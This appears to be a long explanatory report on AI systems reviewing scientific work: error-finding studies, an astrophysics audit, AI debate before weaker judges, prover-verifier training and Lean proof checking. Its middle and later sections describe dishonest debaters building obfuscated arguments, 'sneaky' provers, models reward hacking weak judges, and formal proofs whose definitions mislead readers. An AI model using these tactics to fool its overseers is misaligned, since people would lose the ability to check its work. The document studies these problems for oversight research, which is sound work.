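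| Reviewer | Correct | Importance (0–2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Weakest human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong, compared with one in thirteen of the best human reviewer's. But its correct criticisms were more important, and it did better overall than the best human. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human on the combined measure.

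The limit of five criticisms may have helped the models, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. The human reviewers made about nine criticisms each, including small ones that lower the average importance. Importance is also partly a matter of opinion. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86 percent of the time on whether it was correct and 60 percent on its importance.

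The scientists most often complained that an AI reviewer did not know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2's review of a particle-physics paper, for example, included the objection that the analysis was not documented well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. An expert replied that this was true but irrelevant, because the collaboration at CERN keeps that information internal and nobody expects it in a paper.

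Another frequent complaint was that the AI reviewer reported something missing that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on future air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper corrected for it in an equation and seven lines of text. An outsider could catch that mistake by searching the paper for "bias" or "calibration", but would have no way of knowing what physicists at CERN normally publish.

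The models did laborious checks more thoroughly than people did, such as testing statistical assumptions, comparing the summary with the results, and reading the code. One scientist was impressed that a model had opened the code at all, and admitted to not doing so regularly because it takes too long.

### Claude against paid experts

In October 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviewers with stronger human reviewers. It used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to help authors improve a draft before they send it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a custom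 prompt and web search.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company than Claude, did most of the judging. It compared the human and AI reviews of each manuscript in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that Claude won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the other two had no consistent winner. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that an AI had written one of the reviews, and preferred Claude's in 26 of the 30.

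The editors had not read the manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking without them. Both could compare how thorough and well argued the reviews were, but had little way to check which was right. A fluent review may impress an editor for the same reasons a fluent paper impresses an outsider.

Further checks make this less worrying. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI's review in at least 132 pairs when it had the full manuscript. King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and counted 5.5 percent of the AI's claims as incorrect, compared with 15.9 percent of the human reviewers'. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) adds that the AI kept its advantage when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the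 human reviews in the AI's style.

In Kim and colleagues' study, though, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models they tested, and the manuscripts came from different fields. The two studies also defined mistakes differently. King and Worthington marked a claim as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. They would not have marked a complaint like the one about CERN as wrong, because nothing in the paper contradicts it.

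Other recent comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a 2026 study of 119 articles in BMJ Open, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

King and Worthington disclose that they helped create rapidPeer, which is a conflict of interest, although their result is not favorable to the service. They did not test whether AI reviews led to better papers or could help an editor decide what to publish. They counted errors in the reviews, but not the faults in the manuscripts that the reviews left out. An outsider who gets a short list of criticisms also needs to know how many faults are missing from it.

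### Grading merit

AI reviewers do less well at judging how good an idea is. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models propose hypotheses for questions from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They asked the scientists who wrote those preprints to rate the hypotheses from 1 to 9 on qualities such as novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

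Three AI judges rated hypotheses on the same scales the scientists used. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings using the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. No judge got above 0.35 on any quality, which means that the AI ratings accounted for at most about 12 percent (r squared) of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the AI judges to use extreme scores made little difference.

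The AI judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the human ones 4.36. Bao and colleagues found nothing in the experts' ratings to support this preference. When the researchers had AI judges choose between two hypotheses instead of scoring them, the judges agreed with the scientists 53 to 61 percent of the time, and their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

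Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a similar split between AI judges and domain experts over research questions. They used AI to reconstruct 1,434 questions that had led to published computer science papers, and had models write alternatives from the same background literature. The AI judges rated the models' questions as highly novel and often preferred them to the reconstructed ones. The experts preferred the reconstructed questions and found many of the models' questions too narrow or too close to a single earlier paper.

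The scoring favored the models, since it compared the best of five AI-written questions with one from the authors. Both versions of the test had this advantage, so it cannot explain why the judges' preference became even stronger when they saw the questions side by side. When the researchers asked the AI judges explicitly about narrowness, the results came closer to the experts' opinion. The judges could apparently detect this weakness, but did not take it into account when asked a general question about novelty.

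The same model might be good at finding faults but bad at grading merit, for several reasons. A fault is usually in the paper itself, so the reviewer can quote it and anyone can check. Judging novelty and importance takes knowledge from outside the paper, which the reviewer may not have. Unfamiliar wording can also make an old idea seem new. Finally, a model asked for faults has to write something critical, but when asked for a score it can give every paper the same moderately good one.

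The AI judge in *Into the Unknown* showed the same pattern. It was reliable on whether papers had reached their goals but not on their scientific quality. The two skills overlap, though, because a reviewer who finds a fault still has to say how serious it is. The particle-physics reviewer, for example, found a real omission but misjudged its importance.

Poor grading may also be fixable. The judges in Bao and colleagues' study were models from 2025, and a small model that the researchers trained on the scientists' preferences did up to 27 percent better than the leading AI judges. It also agreed with the scientists more often than human reviewers agree with each other. Pacchiardi and Zhang (2026) compared six leading models with paid experts who had evaluated economics and social-science papers. On several criteria, the best models' ratings were about as close to the experts' as they could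 be, given how much the experts disagreed with each other. These models rated complete papers, which gave them much more to go on than one-sentence hypotheses would.

The author of a text can also mislead an AI reviewer, on purpose or by accident.

### Searching for errors

AI reviewers have quickly become much better at finding errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (May 2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 errors, each serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model found about 21 percent of them. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well models detect a set list of error types in economics papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one found 99 percent.

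The 99 percent applies to papers with a single error of a type on the list. Models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper had more than one, and their confidence scores were not reliable enough to show when a human should take over. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim their list covers every error such a paper could have.

Mathematics offers an unusually good test, because a single counterexample can disprove a proposed theorem. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n holds from n = 1 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Finding this counterexample takes some work, but a reader can check it with one multiplication.

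Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for counterexamples, which they then verified and sorted by severity. He describes the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts. Among 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, about 6 percent had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. Another 30 percent had an error that was easy to fix.

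Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, the rate of major errors fell to 1.5 percent. Only two papers had major errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 percent. Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also suggests that models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI wrote. If so, some of the apparent improvement would be due to errors the models missed.

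Another mathematician, Castillo-Ramirez (2026), describes a smaller test in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas he knows. The AI reported mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper of his own, whose last section he had long doubted. Five out of five is encouraging but not conclusive, since it would happen about one time in six even if only 70 percent of such reports were right.

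### The astrophysics audit

In November 2026, a much larger search caused an argument. Casey Handmer's website published an audit of astrophysics papers, done with Claude Opus 5.5, that reported 872 major errors. The announcement said the project had audited 50,000 papers.

Durrett (2026) points out in *In defense of astrophysics* that nearly all of these papers received only a shallow screening for signs such as plagiarism, retraction or leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 that the project added later. That is about 1.3 major errors per paper, high enough to raise doubts about what the audit counted as major.

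Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, relied on a colleague, the astrophysicist Paul Torrey, to judge a few of the claims. The first claim on the list concerned a 2015 paper about why galaxies with more stars contain more of the heavy elements. The paper reported that computer simulations matched observations. Astronomers cannot measure a galaxy's heavy elements directly, so they estimate them from its light with a conversion formula, called a calibration. According to the audit, the match depended on using different calibrations for different periods of cosmic history.

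Torrey thought the 2015 paper's wording was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. He found the audit's proposed correction barely readable, and objected that it relied too heavily on one calibration, which specialists generally avoid because they know how uncertain each calibration is. Torrey had little reason to defend the 2015 paper, since he had co-written one of the papers that criticised its claim.

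The AI reviewer's objection sounds careful, and an outsider would probably have accepted it. It resembles the complaints about field norms in Kim and colleagues' study. Durrett writes that many of the 872 reported errors were the AI's own mistakes and that experts could spot them quickly, but Torrey examined only a few, in papers he happened to know. His checks are enough to discredit the total, but not to estimate how many of the other reported errors are real.

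### When most alarms are false

A reviewer can be fairly accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, if errors are rare. Suppose that 5 percent of the papers in a field have a major error. An AI reviewer flags 80 percent of those, and also flags 10 percent of the sound papers. Out of 1,000 papers, 50 have a major error and the reviewer flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound papers. The share of flags that are right is

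40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

About 70 percent of the flagged papers are therefore sound. Of the 865 papers the reviewer does not flag, ten have a major error. A clean result lowers the chance of a major error from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. This is useful, but much of the reassurance comes from major errors already being rare.

The flags would be much more reliable if the reviewer raised fewer false alarms or if more of the papers had major errors. If the reviewer flagged only 1 percent of sound papers, about 81 percent of its flags would be right. If half of the papers had a major error, as could easily be true of papers from a weak research agent, about 89 percent of the original reviewer's flags would be right. The same criticism from the same model is therefore more credible when it concerns an unchecked AI-written paper than when it concerns a famous paper that specialists have used for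 ten years. Most of the papers in the astrophysics audit were probably closer to the second kind.

Some systems have done much better than 30 percent on published papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a GPT-5-based checker that looks only for objective mistakes in AI research papers. Human experts checked 316 mistakes it had reported and confirmed 83.2 percent. That figure counts individual mistakes, many of which may be minor, so it doesn't mean that 83 percent of the flagged papers had a major error.

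A mathematician like Castillo-Ramirez can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the proof, but an outsider with ten flags, of which about three are right, may have no way to tell which three. The outsider can check some of the flags if the reviewer is asked to quote the passage and supply a test, such as a counterexample or a few lines of code.

### Errors that every model misses

Using several AI reviewers seems an obvious way to miss fewer errors. If three reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors and their misses are independent, only 2.7 percent of errors get past all three. But suppose that a fifth of all errors are invisible to every model, perhaps because they depend on laboratory knowledge that nobody has written down. Each reviewer still misses 30 percent overall, so it must miss 12.5 percent of the visible errors, which are the other four-fifths. All three now miss

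0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.20

or about 20 percent of all errors, and adding a hundred more models would not bring the figure below that.

Adding a human expert who finds only 30 percent of errors, about as many as the BMJ's reviewers found, would help more than adding a fourth model. A fourth model would leave the share of errors that everyone misses at 20 percent. The expert would reduce it to about 14 percent, if equally likely to find any error, including those the models can't find.

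Some errors are probably invisible to every model, though nobody knows what fraction. Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms in Schwartz's physics paper. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21 percent of the pairs compared, and two human reviewers in only 3 percent. The models may have agreed partly because they all picked out the most important faults. Still, three AI reviewers together made only 46 percent of the criticisms that human reviewers had made, although they commented on 83 percent of the parts of the papers that the humans had criticized.

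Shared blind spots matter even more if the author has already used an AI reviewer, as Gehrunger believes many mathematicians now do. With the figures above, an author who fixes everything one model finds leaves 30 percent of the original errors, and no model can detect two-thirds of those. A reader's AI reviewer, which would normally catch 70 percent of errors, then catches only about 29 percent of the remaining ones. A clean report on such a paper is weak evidence that it is correct, and the reader may not know that the author had already run an AI check.

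Human experts can also acquire these blind spots. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* warns that two reviewers who see the same AI report can make the same mistakes and overlook the same things. One remedy it considers is to give the report to only one of them. A reader who knows a specialist can similarly ask for the specialist's own opinion before sharing what the AI reviewer found.

If no specialist is available, the reader could ask a second model to answer the first one's criticisms. In the air-pollution example, the second model could simply have quoted the equation the reviewer overlooked. The dispute over galaxy calibrations would have been harder for an outsider to settle, because both sides could have quoted real papers.

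## Having AI systems argue before a less informed judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge who knows less than either of them. They intended this as a training method, with a reward for the system that convinces the judge. A reader can use the same arrangement to judge a finished text, and asking one model to answer another's criticisms is a rough form of such a debate.

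In the basic game, both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The systems may agree, but most experiments assign them opposite answers. In an example from Irving and colleagues about choosing a vacation, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply attacks a weak point in the last statement, so the judge follows a single line of argument and doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

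### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Long calculations suit this method well. Suppose a paper estimates how much rust forms on a steel bar over 1,024 days. The bar gains 0.02 milligrams for every humid hour in a weather log, and the paper's running total ends at 61.40 milligrams. Bob says it should be 61.30.

Alice, who defends the paper, states the total after day 512. If Bob accepts it, the error must come later, and if he rejects it, there is an error in the first half. They keep halving the disputed part this way, and after ten halvings only one day is left. Both accept a total of 23.10 milligrams after day 386, but Alice says it was 23.34 a day later and Bob says 23.24. The log shows seven humid hours on day 387. At 0.02 milligrams per humid hour, that adds 0.14, so Bob is right. The reader has settled the dispute without knowing anything about rust.

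A calculation with a million steps would take only twenty halvings. But the method settles only what the two sides dispute. If the figure of 0.02 milligrams is wrong and both sides accept it, the reader will never find out. Two copies of the same model probably share many such mistakes.

Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The critic has to name the first mistake, such as a lemma on page 1,729, and cannot switch to another if the other side defends that step successfully. The dispute might end with a small inference about objects the judge has never heard of. If both sides accept that A is unique, that each such object has exactly one partner, and that B is the partner of A, the judge can see that B is unique too.

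They expected this to leave readers uneasy, and wondered whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. The worry is reasonable because ordinary words often have special meanings in technical fields. In the branch of mathematics they used for their example, "unique" usually means unique apart from a kind of relabelling.

### What the theory proves

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An opponent needs only one objection that the judge understands to expose a lie. But refuting a false sentence can take a page of specialised argument, and a judge who can't follow it may side with the liar. Irving and colleagues accept that experiments are needed to test whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

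They also proved a theorem about an idealised version in which the judge is a fast computer program, H. If one system can give H a solution to check, H can settle any question in NP, the class of quick-to-check problems. If two systems debate before H, it can settle any question in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. Most researchers believe this class is much larger. Alice wins the debate about a question q if

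∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

She has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ Bob gives, she has an answer x₂, and so on, until H rules in her favour.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power. It does not show that people judge well enough for debate to work, or that training produces debaters close to perfect. Irving and colleagues describe such results only as analogies. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the honest side might need an exponential number of computing steps. They designed versions in which a much smaller, polynomial number is enough.

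### Experiments with short stories

The first tests with natural language used people as debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had writers argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about long passages. The arguments did not help readers choose. The group's second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. The judges were 16 people who had done well in a pilot. They had up to five minutes per judgment and could look at the passage. They did slightly worse with the arguments than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

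In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people at New York University, including 12 from its debate team, took turns debating and judging questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge short quotes that the software verified as genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. When people argued, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but there was no detectable difference when GPT-4 argued. GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotes and at lying convincingly.

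In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the newer GPT-4 Turbo, sampled 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one. This time the AI debaters helped human judges. In all these experiments the judges chose between two answers.

| Study | Debaters | Judge's access to the story | Correct without arguments | Correct with one adviser | Correct with debate |
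|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, second experiment | People | Up to five minutes | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotes only | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotes only | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotes only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In further tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. Debaters were also more persuasive when they defended the right answer, so lying seems to have been harder, at least on these questions.

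### Missing information and missing expertise

The judges who benefited from debate could understand everything they saw. They lacked only access to the story, and a genuine quote in plain English could settle an argument. Irving and colleagues had proposed this kind of test, in which the debater "knows more" than the judge, as a substitute for one in which the debater "thinks better".

By contrast, someone reading a technical paper outside their field usually has the whole text but cannot tell what follows from it. A certified quote from Schwartz's physics draft would have proved that the central formula was there, but not that Claude had taken it from a different physical system.

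Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only "a limited notion of expertise gap". Khan and colleagues add that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent another story and the judge could not find out. Debate failed in the 2022 experiments, where judges could see the passage, which suggests that much of its later success came from giving judges evidence they lacked. The 2022 debates were also shorter and had different rules, so this may not be the whole explanation.

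### Tests with science questions

The judges in a recent experiment were closer to the position of an outsider. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Non-experts recruited online chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

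Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group, people questioned a single adviser assigned to one of the two statements. Their share of correct choices fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, although they became more confident.

Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but final accuracy was low. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people ended up with the right answer, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The debates corrected many misconceptions, but readers ended up perhaps slightly more accurate than chance. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. When Carro and colleagues pooled these participants with others who had read debates before a group discussion, those who were at least 75 percent confident were right 74 percent of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted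 by confidence, gave the right answer 65.3 percent of the time.

The statements were also much simpler than a technical paper, since they concerned facts and involved no long chain of reasoning. No domain expert had verified them. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse.

Another experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), covered claims about COVID-19 and similar subjects on which people often have firm views. Human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time.

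Comparing debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time also makes debate look better than it may be in practice. Researchers chose this adviser to represent a worst case, but an ordinary chatbot is usually meant to give the right answer. In the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who received extra AI assistance judged no better overall than people who only consulted a strong model. The paper's authors knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any form of extra assistance had beaten consulting the model alone.

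Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. Their judges were AI models that assessed answers to programming and logic problems, and a critic could agree or disagree with each answer. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony instead of checking them.

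One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. If this carries over to people, a reader with an hour would do better to get one good critique and spend the rest of the time checking it. An outsider who cannot check the critique is in the same position as the judges who gained nothing.

Debate may be more useful while developers are training a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weaker AI judge graded a model's answers to mathematics problems. With only the judge, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic kept the judge useful for longer and led to more accurate answers. However, the researchers had to constrain the model and the critic, since critics can also learn to exploit a judge.

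### Flaws that neither side can find

In the corrosion example, Bob knew the right total at every midpoint. If he had known only that the final figure was wrong, he would have had to guess ten times in a row which half to dispute, and he would have found the error about one time in a thousand.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can often create this situation deliberately. They had been running debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. A debater defending a wrong answer could build a long argument with a few fatal mistakes without knowing where the mistakes were, and the honest opponent could not find them either. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

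To build such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, repeating the process many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the claims will almost certainly be false, but each sounds like something an honest person might say.

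Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A mathematical test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who denies this picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to solve an extremely hard factoring problem to say which. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest side's proof must also contain a mistake somewhere. A judge could probably see through this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

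The judge sees a complicated argument that one side trusts and the other does not, whether it is honest or dishonest. The steps the judge checks are all correct in an honest argument and almost all correct in a dishonest one. The judge could therefore tell them apart only by checking very thoroughly, which the debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

The problem can also hurt an honest specialist. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can often be justifiably 90 percent sure of a claim without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts rely on concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. Spelling out the reasoning for a layperson can make it so long that even the expert could no longer find a mistake in it.

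### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

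Suppose that Alice's argument needs 100 claims to be true and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. Bob gives every claim a probability of 99 percent. If Alice objects that his figure for one claim is too low, she will be right 99 times out of 100, but by only one percentage point. The other time, the claim is false and she is wrong by 99 points. On average she gains

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

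Alice cannot beat Bob's estimates, which imply that one of the 100 claims is probably false. Bob can therefore defeat the argument without knowing which claim is false.

Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument. If all 100 claims are true, Alice can correct each of his figures by only one point, yet her conclusion depends on all 100 of those points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, meaning that small changes in the claims' probabilities must not greatly change the conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 claims fails this condition, but one that rests on ten separate tests, any six of which would be enough, is much more likely to meet it.

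An honest prover can always win if it can find at least one stable way to divide the argument into claims it can settle. Even without stability, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using a comparable amount of computing. The method is therefore cautious and rejects some correct arguments, probably including long proofs in which every step matters. The guarantees also depend on a person judging the smallest claims correctly, which an outsider may not be able to do.

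The paper itself shows how hard long arguments are to check. The main theorem in its first version contained an error that came from its definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the revised version of July 2026.

### Training a writer to be checkable

Developers can also train the writer to produce text that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, got slower and worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

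The researchers then trained the writer against a much smaller checker model. In each round, the checker first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The writer then practised two roles. It earned rewards for solutions that the checker accepted, but these had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The next round's checker trained on both kinds of solution.

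Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check. But the helpful writer solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

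The training also produced a writer whose wrong solutions contained increasingly subtle flaws. Practice against those solutions seems to have mattered. When the researchers rewarded the writer only for convincing the checker, people's accuracy did not change significantly, though that result comes from a small pilot with design flaws. Asking a chatbot to rewrite a paper more clearly involves no such practice, so the new version may be easier to read without being easier to check.

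This training requires problems with known answers, and grade-school mathematics is far simpler than a research paper. Training went badly when the checker was about a ten-thousandth of the writer's size, and also when the two were the same size.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem in whatever way works best, and the other learns to translate the solution into a checkable form with the same answer. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI system's own reasoning is short, a version that a person could check may have too many steps for the system to write out.

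## Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check far more steps than a person could read. A proof assistant is a program that lets an author write a proof as code and then checks each step. Mathematicians most often use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

Writing proofs that a computer can check used to be very slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof about the densest way to stack spheres took about 20 years of human work. AI systems can now do most of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had taken 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

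The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks each step of a proof, and it rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The reader no longer has to sample steps to look for errors, but still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one stated in the paper.

### A theorem in one line

A complete Lean theorem can be very short. This one is from Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*:

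```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement, between the colon and the `:=`, is `2 + 2 = 4`. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean works out 2 + 2, gets 4, and the rule applies. Lean's library supplies the definitions of 2, 4, + and =, so they don't appear on the line.

A reader who trusts the kernel can ignore everything after `:=`, whether it is three letters or several million lines. But the reader still has to know what the statement means, and that depends on the definitions. Lean also accepts this theorem:

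```
theorem three_minus_five : 3 - 5 = 0 := rfl
```

Lean accepts a proof that 3 - 5 = 0. By default, it treats 3 and 5 as natural numbers, which cannot be negative, and its subtraction for natural numbers gives 0 whenever the usual answer would be below zero. The proof is valid, but "three minus five is zero" is a bad summary of it because it omits this definition of subtraction.

Lean users know about this convention, but it could easily mislead an outsider. Suppose an AI system produces a checked proof that a pension fund's assets minus its debts can never be negative. If the code uses natural numbers, the theorem is true of every fund, even one whose debts exceed its assets.

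Authors can also write their own definitions. Many people learn at school that a prime is a number divisible only by 1 and itself, which, taken literally, makes 1 a prime. One of Sonny's test files treats 1 as prime, and others appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Every kernel Sonny tried accepted the three files that rely on odd definitions or types, and only reading the statement and its definitions exposed them.

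For standard concepts, the best protection is Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. A statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions leaves its author little room to mislead. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes that someone could in theory subtly change a definition in Mathlib itself, but many people would have to overlook the change.

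### Correct code beside a wrong proof

AI-written mathematics often comes as a paper with Lean code attached, and it is natural to assume that the code confirms the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show why it may not. They take the true claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

and give it a faulty proof, which factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is right and the code compiles, but the written proof is as wrong as before.

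They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest estimate in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker than the paper's. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

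Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative estimate in a new paper is relying on prose that the kernel did not check.

### Buzzard's four questions

In a November 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions that people should ask before they trust AI-written Lean code.

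He first asks whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof.

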